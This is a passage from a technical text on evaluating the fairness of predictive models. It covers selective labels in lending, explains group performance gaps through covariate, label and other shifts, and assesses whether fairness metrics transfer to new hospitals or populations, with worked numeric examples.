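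*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the width of this range depends on the share of cases that people refused and the AI system would approve. It comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also show how to combine two sets of human decisions from a randomised trial. Suppose a model would approve 100 applicants in each arm of the trial. Strict officers in one arm approve 60 of these applicants, and 58 repay. Lenient officers in the other arm approve 65, and 15 default. The applicants in the two arms differ only by chance, so at least 58 of every 100 such applicants would repay and at least 15 would default. That leaves 27 whose outcomes are uncertain, compared with 35 if we use only the lenient officers' decisions.

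A trial that compares officers working with and without AI advice can measure the relative change in the true positive rate, even though the rate itself remains unknown. Both arms have the same number of good payers, apart from chance. If each arm has 1,000 applicants and officers approve 630 good payers without advice and 680 with it, the advice saves 50 good payers from refusal and raises the true positive rate by about 8% (680/630), however many good payers there are. The same comparison within each group would show which group the advice helps more. The method assumes that advice affects an applicant's chance of repaying only by changing whether they get the loan.

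Regulators may also want to know whether a lender could have used a better model. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on this frontier if no other algorithm does better on one of three measures without doing worse on another. The measures are the error in each of two groups and the size of the fairness gap between them. With selective labels, neither an algorithm's errors nor the frontier is known exactly. Bounding them separately would be a mistake, because the same missing outcomes affect both.

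Liu and colleagues derive the exact set of fairness-accuracy frontiers that the data allow when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means demographic parity. They make no assumptions about why outcomes are missing. They also give a test of whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those values are.

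A small example shows how such an alternative can exist. A lender's model refuses all applicants of a certain type, but officers had approved 60 of every 100 of them, and 57 of those 60 repaid. Refusing all 100 would therefore produce at least 57 errors, while approving them would produce at most 43, counting the 3 who defaulted and the 40 whose outcomes are unknown. If this type is equally common in both groups, approving these applicants improves accuracy for both groups and leaves the gap in approval rates unchanged. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues estimate the frontier by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features. This is the same assumption that failed when the officers used interviews.

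## Explaining a performance gap between groups

A system can perform differently in two groups even when the evaluation covers the right population, uses a correct outcome label and has no missing outcomes. The gap may come from a flaw in the model, but it can also appear when the model predicts as well as its inputs allow.

A hospital measures a blood marker with three levels. In both groups, the risk of a disease is 10% at the low level, 40% at the middle level and 80% at the high level. The hospital flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, so it flags only patients at the high level.

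| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the low, middle and high levels | 600, 200, 200 | 200, 400, 400 |
| Ill patients | 300 | 500 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 40 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 53% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

Every risk estimate is correct, and patients with the same marker level get the same decision. The error rates differ only because the groups have different mixes of marker levels. The hospital flags nobody at the low and middle levels, which include 47% of the ill patients in group 1 and 36% of those in group 2.

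Error rates depend on everyone's risk, including people far from the cutoff, so they are a poor guide to whether the cutoff was the same for both groups. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality. It also affects an older test for discrimination, which compares how often decisions about each group succeed, such as how often borrowers repay. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality made this test misleading in practice.

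Such gaps can arise even if the outcome is equally common in both groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives an example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. We should expect ten heads in each room.

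An algorithm that reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half is as accurate as possible. It doesn't use the room, but it still misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B, because room A has more clear-cut cases.

### Groups as shifted populations

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Stephen Pfohl and colleagues treat groups as populations that differ by a distribution shift. Their causal graphs connect group membership to the features or the outcome only through unrecorded factors, so the graphs don't require race or sex to be a cause.

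In two of their settings, the features influence the outcome, as smoking influences cancer:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different mixes of features, but people with the same features have the same risk. This is the hospital example.
- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same mix of features, but an unrecorded factor gives them different risks at the same features.

In the other two, the outcome influences the features, as a disease causes symptoms:

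- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group, but ill people have the same symptoms in both, and so do healthy people.
- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common, but its symptoms differ between the groups.

Pfohl and colleagues then ask which fairness criteria each graph guarantees for a Bayes-optimal predictor:

| Shift | Sufficiency | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
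| Outcome | Guaranteed if the model uses group membership | Not guaranteed |
| Label | Guaranteed if the model uses group membership | Guaranteed if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation | Guaranteed if the model uses group membership | Not guaranteed |

When the difference between groups is not just covariate shift, group membership carries information about risk that the other features lack. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes from age and body mass index alone, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. Among Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15%, close to 2% had diabetes. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%, so relying on the model would have denied these patients a useful test. Adding race and ethnicity to the model removed this systematic error.

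Label shift is the only setting in which an optimal model can be guaranteed to have equal error rates across groups. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, and that 500 of 1,000 people are ill in group 1 but only 100 of 1,000 in group 2. The model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. If it uses only the test result, it assigns everyone who tests positive a risk of 77% and flags them all, so the error rates are equal. If it also uses group membership, it assigns people who test positive in group 2 their correct risk of 47% and flags none of them, so the group's true positive rate falls from 80% to zero.

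None of the four settings guarantees that an optimal model will perform equally well on average in both groups. Even when the error rates match in the label shift example, 15% of decisions are wrong in group 1 and 11% in group 2.

### Controlled evaluation

To find out whether a particular difference between the groups accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation:

1. Choose a control variable $V$, which can be the features $X$, the outcome $Y$ or the model's score $R$.
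2. Weight every person in the whole population by $P(A=a\mid V)$, the probability that someone with their value of $V$ belongs to group $a$. The weighted population then has the same distribution of $V$ as the group.
3. Calculate the performance metric in the weighted population and call it $M_a$.
4. Subtract $M_a$ from the metric in the group itself. The difference is $T_a$.

In the hospital, group 1 makes up three quarters of all patients at the low level and one third at each other level. Weighting the 2,000 patients by these shares gives 600, 200 and 200, which is group 1's mix. The true positive rate is 60% in the unweighted population (480/800) and 53% in the weighted one (160/300). Group 1's rate is also 53%, so $T_1$ is zero and the mix of marker levels accounts for the whole difference. Controlling for the outcome instead would give all ill patients the same weight, so the population's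 rate would stay at 60% and $T_1$ would be −7 points.

If score and outcome are independent of group given the control variable, written $\{R,Y\}\perp A\mid V$, then $T_a$ is zero for any metric, apart from chance. A value clearly different from zero is therefore evidence against that independence. The exact hypothesis depends on the control variable:

| Control variable | Hypothesis tested | In words |
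|---|---|---|
| $X$, if the model uses only $X$ | $Y\perp A\mid X$ | People with the same features have the same risk |
| $Y$ | $R\perp A\mid Y$ | People with the same outcome get similar scores |
| $R$ | $Y\perp A\mid R$ | The same score means the same risk (sufficiency) |

If the model doesn't use group membership, controlling for $X$ should remove the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for $Y$ should remove it under label shift. If the model does use group membership and is optimal for each group, controlling for $R$ removes the gap in every setting.

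The method can also reveal a problem when there is hardly any gap. Suppose the hospital's developer used only data from group 1, and middle-level patients in group 2 have a risk of 60%. The hospital should flag these patients but doesn't. The true positive rate is 53% in group 1 and 55% in group 2 (320/580), so an ordinary comparison would look reassuring. Controlling for the marker gives a comparison rate of 49% for group 1 and 58% for group 2. Group 2's actual rate is lower than its mix of marker levels would predict, because the hospital misses 240 ill patients at the middle level.

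We can also split this two-point gap into a part due to the mix of marker levels and a part due to the risks. Giving group 1 the same mix of marker levels as group 2 would raise its true positive rate from 53% to 64%, and then giving it group 2's risks would lower the rate to 55%. If we changed the risks first, the rate would fall to 47%, and changing the mix would then raise it to 55%. The mix therefore contributes either 11 points or 8, depending on the order.

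The choice of reference group sometimes changes even the sign of a factor's estimated contribution to a gap. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* when they compared the deaths of men and women in intensive care. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way to split gaps in outcomes such as wages. In one set of patients, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. The men's condition on admission appeared to add 2.1 points to the gap when women were the reference group and to subtract 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

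Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 overlapping subsets of the data. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model, so more sophisticated models did not solve the problem. The researchers advise reporting both directions. Another option is to compare the groups only where their features overlap, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does by using a shared distribution of features.

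### Simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested controlled evaluation on simulated data with one feature, two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. In each setting, they trained models with and without group membership as an input on 50,000 people and tested them on another 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. With one exception, discussed below, controlling for the feature removed the gap only under covariate shift. Controlling for the outcome removed it only under label shift, and only for models that didn't use group membership. Adding group membership improved predictions in the other settings, but a higher true positive rate often came with a higher false positive rate.

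They then analysed Californian responses to a US census survey, for which the true causal graph is unknown. In one task, models predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, and in the other, whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. The comparison covered six racial and ethnic groups.

| | Income | Public coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 950,000 | 729,000 |
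| Lowest and highest outcome rates | 20% (Hispanic), 50% (white) | 29% (Asian), 51% (Black) |
| Benefit of adding race and ethnicity | Minor | Better predictions for nearly all groups |
| Do the features explain the performance gaps? | To a greater degree | Generally not |
| Groups for which a model without race and ethnicity violated sufficiency | "Other" | Nearly all |

The income task therefore looks closer to covariate shift. Its features include occupation, education and working hours, which together predict earnings well. In the coverage task, the features seem to omit something that affects insurance and varies by race. The test can't identify it, but it could be the income of other household members.

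The "Other" group in the income data combined Native American and Pacific Islander respondents and had only 8,910 people. Training a separate model for each group corrected the violation of sufficiency for this group, but adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small.

### When a controlled evaluation misleads

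Controlling for the marker can remove the gap even when the model is bad. Under a bad rule that flagged only patients at the low level, the hospital would find 20% of the ill patients in group 1 and 4% in group 2. Controlling for the marker would remove this gap because any rule based only on the marker treats the groups alike at each level. In practice, a model trained on few members of group 2 may be inaccurate at the levels where most of them are. The evaluator should therefore also check whether a better model is possible, for example by training one with more data from that group.

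Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default equally often, the score satisfies sufficiency. The bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas, a practice known as redlining.

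The test is also not very informative when the features almost determine a person's group. Nearly everyone with a given value of $X$ then belongs to the same group, so the weighted population consists almost entirely of the group we are comparing it with, and $T_a$ will be close to zero whatever caused the gap. This was the exception in the simulations, where controlling for the feature removed the gap even though the true risks differed. An evaluator should check how well the features predict group membership before trusting a result near zero.

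Selection into the data can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist in the population. In one simulation, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. At these rates, 100 patients with a middle level of the marker, 40 of them ill, would have an apparent risk of 29% (20/68) in the first group and 17% (10/58) in the second, although the true risk is 40% in both. A controlled evaluation would wrongly indicate that the marker means something different in each group.

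Selection that depends only on features and group is less harmful, because a model that is optimal for each group in the selected data still satisfies sufficiency in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, such a model still satisfies sufficiency, but its scores no longer equal the true risks. If selection depends on the outcome and also on features or group, sufficiency is not guaranteed.

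### An explained gap can still be unjust

When $X$ explains a gap, the evaluator knows where the difference lies, but not whether it is acceptable. Suppose group 2 has higher marker levels because its members live beside a polluting factory. Even if the hospital's model is accurate and the marker accounts for the whole gap, the group has been unfairly exposed to disease. Changing the model would not reduce the pollution, but the evaluator still should not describe the gap as harmless.

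A gap can also be explained by dividing it among causal paths. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Zhang and Bareinboim split the difference in error rates into the protected attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect and a spurious part due to common causes. This requires a graph in which the attribute can have effects, so the earlier objections to treating race as a cause apply. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses a similar split for differences in predictions and requires the effect along every path to be zero unless the path counts as a "business necessity". As in the Berkeley case, the mathematics does not determine which paths qualify.

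### Equal error rates or accurate predictions

The hospital could give both groups the same error rates, but only by treating equally risky patients differently. To match group 2's rates of 64% and 16%, it could flag all 200 high-level patients in group 1, 72 of the 200 at the middle level and 32 of the 600 at the low level. It would then flag 32 patients with a 10% risk but not 128 with a 40% risk. Errors in group 1 would rise from 180 to 220.

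*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a general lower bound. Let $p$ be the overall outcome rate, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the rates in the two groups, and $\Delta$ the difference in how often the system flags them. If the groups have equal error rates but different outcome rates, then

$$P(\hat Y\ne Y)\ge\min(p,1-p)\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{|p_1-p_2|}\right).$$

If the hospital also had to flag both groups equally often, $\Delta$ would be zero, but at least 40% of its decisions would be wrong, which is no better than flagging nobody.

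In the diabetes data, equalising the rates of missed cases would leave some patients in both groups worse off. With a risk cutoff of 1.5% for everyone, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that cutoffs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. Some white patients would then have a test that isn't worthwhile for them on balance, and some Asian patients who would benefit from testing wouldn't be tested. For reasons like these, Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour the most accurate risk estimates and a single cutoff, though they accept that different standards may be justified when decisions have wider effects, such as on the distribution of wealth.

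Equal error rates also have defenders. Hardt, Price and Srebro argued in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that equalized odds penalises models that perform well only on the majority, which gives developers a reason to improve predictions for everyone else. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone go further in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), arguing that predictive models can themselves be just or unjust, separately from the decisions people make with them. On this view, a model that performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group is open to moral criticism whatever its later effects.

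Hedden's coin example doesn't refute these arguments, because the rooms in it have no history of oppression and don't influence how the coins land. He acknowledges this and claims only that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Critics writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reply that his argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, treats a violated criterion as evidence of unfairness that further facts can outweigh or explain away. His main example is COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely to have been labelled high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both races. Fleisher gives more weight to the false positives because they show who is harmed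 by unnecessary detention. He also attributes the difference in rearrest rates, which makes the two criteria conflict, to injustice.

The case for equal error rates seems stronger for detention than for diabetes screening. A patient bears most of the burdens of screening and gets most of its benefits, so moving the cutoff away from the best value for that patient does harm and brings little benefit. Detention burdens the defendant to protect other people, so it is reasonable to ask whether innocent members of one group bear more of that burden. Equalising error rates may also reduce accuracy only modestly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on criminal justice, education and housing programmes that usually found a small loss when developers adjusted a finished model's decisions.

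Better information can help both groups without changing the cutoff for either, but it may not narrow the gap between them. Suppose the hospital adds a second test that identifies every ill patient at the middle level. The true positive rate rises from 53% to 80% in group 1 and from 64% to 96% in group 2, with no additional false alarms. The gap grows from 11 percentage points to 16.

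## Judging whether a result holds in another population

The hospital in the marker example can measure how well its model serves each group of its patients. A second hospital that wants to use the model has recorded few outcomes. It needs to know which of the first hospital's figures hold for its own patients, which it can recalculate and which it must measure again. The answer depends on how the two hospitals differ.

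### Adding the setting to the graph

A selection diagram adds a node $C$ for the setting, with $C=0$ for the source population and $C=1$ for the target population. An arrow from $C$ to a variable means that the variable's distribution may differ between the two settings even among people with the same values of its direct causes, and a missing arrow rules this out. If the second hospital has older patients, $C$ has an arrow to age. Heart disease will then be more common there too, but we draw an arrow from $C$ to heart disease only if people of the same age have different risks at the two hospitals, perhaps because of local air pollution.

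Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list conditions under which three results carry over. They build on Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*. Here $V$ stands for the model's inputs:

| Result | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
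| Error rate at given inputs | $Y\perp C\mid V$ | People with the same inputs have the same risk in both settings |
| Demographic parity gap | $V\perp C\mid A$ | Each group has the same mix of inputs in both settings |
| Equalized odds gap | $V\perp C\mid Y,A$ | In each group, people with the same outcome have the same mix of inputs in both settings |

The condition for the error rate ensures only that people with identical inputs have the same error rate in both hospitals. A hospital's overall error rate also depends on how common each set of inputs is among its patients, so the second hospital has to recalculate it. By contrast, if either of the other two conditions holds, the gap itself is the same in both hospitals.

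We can use d-separation to see which arrows break which condition. Suppose group membership is associated with both the features and the outcome, and the model uses both the features and the group. The table shows what carries over when $C$ has only one arrow:

| The setting changes only | Outcome influences features (disease and symptoms) | Features influence outcome (smoking and cancer) |
|---|---|---|
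| The sizes of the groups | All three | All three |
| The outcome, given its causes | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
| The features, given their causes | None | Error rate at given inputs |

The middle row under "disease and symptoms" is label shift within each group, and the bottom row under "smoking and cancer" is covariate shift. A change in group sizes is the easiest case because it does not change the rates within each group. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability under such changes, so its guarantee covers every demographic mix, but not changes in disease or symptoms within a group.

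### When only prevalence changes

A test flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. The disease then becomes rarer, but it looks the same in those who have it:

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
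| Share flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% (160/240) | 30% (40/135) |

If disease prevalence starts at 20% in two groups and falls to 5% in only one of them, the predictive parity gap grows from zero to 37 percentage points, and the demographic parity gap from zero to 10.5 points. Equalized odds still holds, because the test's error rates among ill people and among healthy people have not changed.

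Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this for any such change. They also show that an informative classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. In the example, prevalence would have to change by the same number of points in both groups.

Under the same assumption, the second hospital can estimate its prevalence without diagnosing anyone. The correction that turned the ledger's recorded share of defaulters into the true share also works for flags, so a flag rate of 13.5% gives a prevalence of $(0.135-0.1)/(0.8-0.1)$, or 5%. The hospital can then calculate the positive predictive value.

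The risk is that the disease may also present differently now. Suppose a vaccine made the remaining cases milder, so that the test now catches only half of them. A flag rate of 13.5% would then mean a prevalence of 8.75%. We can't tell from the flag rate alone whether the true positive rate has dropped by 30 points or stayed the same. Asiaee and Aryan's experiments don't address this risk, because they varied only prevalence. In their simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 points while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to more than 20. Resetting the cutoffs for the new population could cut a demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 3 points to about 15.

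When features influence the outcome, a fall in prevalence can instead lower the true positive rate and leave the positive predictive value unchanged. In the marker example, moving from group 2's mix of marker levels to group 1's lowers the prevalence from 50% to 30% and the true positive rate from 64% to 53%, while the positive predictive value stays at 80%. So a hospital has to know why a disease is rarer among its patients to tell which metric will stay the same.

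### Testing which arrows are present

Given some labelled data from the target population, Schrouff and colleagues test for an arrow from $C$ to each variable in turn. They train a classifier to tell the two settings apart using only that variable's direct causes, and use its output to weight people so that the causes have the same distribution in both settings. They then compare the variable's weighted averages between the settings. Any remaining difference is evidence of an arrow.

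Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger and 30% of older patients at both hospitals. Half of the first hospital's patients are older, compared with 80% at the second, so the overall rates are 20% and 26%. Once we weight both hospitals to have equal numbers of younger and older patients, both rates are 20%, and there is no sign of an arrow from the setting to the disease. For a complex variable such as an image, the researchers compare the output of a model that predicts the diagnosis from it, so the test cannot detect differences that this output does not reflect.

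They applied this to a model that chooses among 26 common skin conditions and an "other" category, using photographs and patients' age and sex. It learned from 12,024 American cases, and the researchers then tried it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Accuracy here means that the right answer was among the model's top three:

| Age | Accuracy, United States | Accuracy, Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
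| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The youngest and oldest groups in Colombia had only 314 and 226 cases, so sampling error could move the 12.86 figure by about 7 points either way. But the same model had a gap of 21 points on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

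The tests found arrows from the setting to all three parts of the data. The Colombian patients were older, three skin conditions differed in frequency after adjusting for age and sex, and the images differed after adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis. Among older women with one common type of growth, for instance, the typical American case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five. So none of the three requirements for carrying a result over was met. The tests could not show whether the three skin conditions really differed in frequency or whether doctors in the two countries labelled them differently, and the two explanations would call for different remedies.

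The second study used an American hospital's intensive care records. The researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients in general units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The pattern of accuracy across age groups did not transfer, although the largest gap was about 7 points in both settings. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7. The researchers found direct effects of the setting on age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments, probably because the unrecorded reason for admission influenced all of them.

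The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units, which cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. The same adjustment made the model less fair in the cardiac units, where the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap tripled from 0.05 to 0.16.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same difficulty in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which studied models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. Correcting the models' use of demographic shortcuts closed fairness gaps on the original data, but this advantage did not hold in new settings. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, had more success by adding synthetic images of underrepresented groups and conditions to the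 training data.

The case for synthetic data is weaker for ordinary tabular records. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, simulated two groups, one of them scarce in the training data. When the features predicted the outcome differently in each group, giving the scarce group more weight or copying its records improved the ranking of its members by risk. A neural network that generated synthetic records helped much less. When the features predicted the outcome the same way in both groups, every method only added noise. They also predicted deaths among heart failure patients, training on records from Boston and Stanford and testing on later records from Stanford. Whether augmentation helped depended on the type of classifier and on how closely the test data resembled the training data. Kumar and Rose conclude that claims that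 a fairness gain will transfer need to be supported with data from the new setting.

### Recalculating a metric by reweighting

A hospital or lender may have to judge whether a result holds for its own population before it has many outcomes of its own. It can recalculate a group's true positive rate if it has the features of its own patients or applicants, and if people with the same features and group have the same outcome probability there as in the original population. It uses the same outcome-model calculation as for selective labels, applied to the target population's mix of features.

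In that lending example, half of the applicants were low-risk, and the model approved only them, which gave a true positive rate of 64%. If only 20% of applicants at a new branch are low-risk, but 90% of low-risk and 50% of high-risk applicants would still repay, the true positive rate falls to $0.18/(0.18+0.40)$, or 31%. If the mix changes in only one of two otherwise identical groups, their true positive rates will differ by 33 points, although neither the model nor anyone's chance of repaying has changed.

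The lender in that example also lacked outcomes for refused applicants. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to correct for both problems at once by multiplying two weights. The first is how many times as common a person's features are in the target population as in the original one, and the second is the inverse of the chance that the person's outcome is on record. High-risk applicants are 1.6 times as common at the new branch, and officers had approved one in five of them, so each one on record counts $1.6\times5=8$ times. Low-risk applicants are 0.4 times as common, and officers had approved four in five, so each one on record counts $0.4\times1.25=0.5$ times. The 360 low-risk and 50 high-risk good payers on record become 180 and 400, which again gives 31%. But the 50 high-risk borrowers make up more than two thirds of the weighted total, so the estimate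 is fragile. In tests on intensive care records, Ulichney and Coston's estimator, which adds a doubly robust correction, came closer to the true performance than methods that corrected for only one of the problems.

Singh and colleagues use the graph earlier, to choose the model's inputs. They look for a set that satisfies both the condition for the error rate and the condition for the chosen fairness metric. A developer with unlabelled target data can then use reweighting to find the most accurate fair model for the target population. Without any target data, the developer can train on the source alone. For demographic parity or equal true positive rates, and under some technical assumptions, the resulting model has the smallest worst-case error of any fair model across all populations that satisfy the two conditions.

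One example is a flu model that uses age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. Clinics measure temperature differently, so the causal graph has an arrow from setting to temperature. In simulations with large shifts, dropping temperature kept the model accurate but made its errors much less equal across age groups. Adding an equalized odds constraint corrected this with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was small, dropping temperature only discarded useful information.

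In a study of kidney injury among about 24,000 intensive care patients, the method reduced the fairness violation by 47% for a 0.8% loss in a measure of accuracy. This was a favourable test because the researchers created the shifts themselves, by removing half of the women from the training data and deleting a blood test from half of the target records. With real shifts, there may be no set of inputs that the method can use. This is the case when the setting directly changes the outcome, and the algorithm then returns no solution. The intensive care graph of Schrouff and colleagues also has no observed variable that the method can use.

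### Bounding the effect of a limited shift

A deployer who can't say exactly how the target population differs may still be able to say by how much. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, turn such limits into bounds on fairness gaps. Under label shift, suppose prevalence in group $a$ changes by at most $B_a$. For two groups,

$$\text{new demographic parity gap}\le\text{old gap}+\sum_a B_a\,|\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a|.$$

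For the test in the prevalence example, if prevalence changes by at most 15 points in each group, the gap can grow by at most $2\times0.15\times0.7=0.21$, or 21 points. It grows that much only if the disease becomes rarer in one group and more common in the other. The formula also implies that demographic parity is less stable for a more accurate test, because the flag rate changes more when prevalence changes.

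Under covariate shift the gap can grow by at most

$$\sum_a\sqrt{\beta_a(1-\beta_a)\operatorname{Var}(w_a)},$$

where $\beta_a$ is the share of the group that the model approves in the source population and $w_a$ is the weight for the change in features. At the new branch, the weights are 0.4 for half of the original applicants and 1.6 for the other half, so their variance is 0.36. With an approval rate of 50%, the bound is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.36}$, or 30 points, and the approval rate does fall by exactly 30 points, from 50% to 20%.

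Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1.6 million American census records, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, and changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 looked mostly like label shift. The bound for changes over time exceeded the actual change in the gap between women and men but was of the same order of magnitude. The bound for differences between states was useful only for some of the cutoffs they tried. When features and prevalence both shift, as in the dermatology study, the sum of the two bounds is not itself a valid bound.

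### Certifying the worst case nearby

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the largest fairness gap among all distributions within a chosen distance of the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to specify a type of shift. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average change in people's features needed to turn one distribution into the other.

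In the simplest version, nobody's features can change by more than a fixed amount. Suppose a model approves 80% of good payers in both groups. In group 1, another 5% of good payers fall just short of the cutoff, and in group 2, 5% are just above it. If the allowed change is enough to move these people across the cutoff, then in the worst case group 1's rate rises to 85% and group 2's falls to 75%, so the auditor can certify only that the gap is at most 10 points.

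If the limit applies to the average change instead, small groups are harder to certify. An average change of 0.01 across the population allows a change of 0.2 for everyone in a group that makes up 5% of it, if nobody else changes. In the worst case, all the harm may therefore fall on a minority, which an auditor could reasonably worry about.

Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 records from a dataset of home loan applications and trained a model on each sample. The worst-case figure was usually higher than the gap in the full dataset, as it should be. This shows that the certificate protects against chance differences between a sample and the full dataset, but not that a new population will be within the chosen distance.

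The method also assigns infinite distance to any change in a person's group or outcome, so every distribution it considers has the same share of ill people in each group as the original data. The certificate therefore does not cover the fall in prevalence from 20% to 5%, however large the distance allowed. This does not matter for equalized odds, because a change in prevalence alone does not change the gap. However, a certificate for demographic parity would not cover the 10.5-point gap.

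### Causal and distance-based descriptions of a shift

A causal graph specifies what can change between populations but does not limit the size of the change. If only prevalence differs, equalized odds carries over whether the disease is twice as common or a hundred times rarer. The lender can also use the graph to find an exact answer, such as the 31% at the new branch, or to identify which data would provide one. However, wrongly omitting a single arrow can invalidate the result, and the resulting error may be of any size.

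Using a distance between populations requires no theory of why they differ, so it suits small changes that nobody can describe in advance. It gives a range instead of an estimate, and someone has to choose the limit on the distance because the source data cannot supply it. It still involves assumptions about causes. Ehyaei and colleagues forbid changes in outcomes, which is an assumption about what the new setting can alter, although they express it through the cost used to define the distance rather than a missing arrow in a causal diagram.

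The causal description seems the better starting point for a move to another country or another kind of hospital unit, because such moves change identifiable things by large amounts. A distance makes more sense for the same hospital next year. An evaluator might also combine the two, using the graph to recalculate the metric and the distance to bound the effect of the small differences that remain.

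### A procedure for the new site

Before collecting any data, the deployer should draw the graph with people who know both sites. The deployer should ask them how patients or applicants reach each site, how staff measure each feature, what treatment people receive and who records the outcome. Each known difference between the sites becomes an arrow from $C$.

The next step is to run the model at the new site without acting on its output, and to record everyone's features and group. These records are enough to measure demographic parity directly, without estimating it from the source data. They also show whether the new site has kinds of people who were rare or absent in the source data, for whom no reweighting will work.

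The deployer then needs outcomes from a random sample, including people whose outcomes would not normally be recorded. The number of people it must diagnose depends on the metric. To estimate a positive predictive value of 30% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital must diagnose about 320 flagged patients in each group. To estimate a true positive rate of 80% as precisely, it needs about 250 ill patients in each group, which at a prevalence of 5% means diagnosing about 5,000 randomly chosen patients per group. If the hospital thinks that only prevalence has changed, it can measure the predictive value in the new population and check that it matches the value calculated from the old error rates and the new flag rate. A mismatch means that something else has changed as well.

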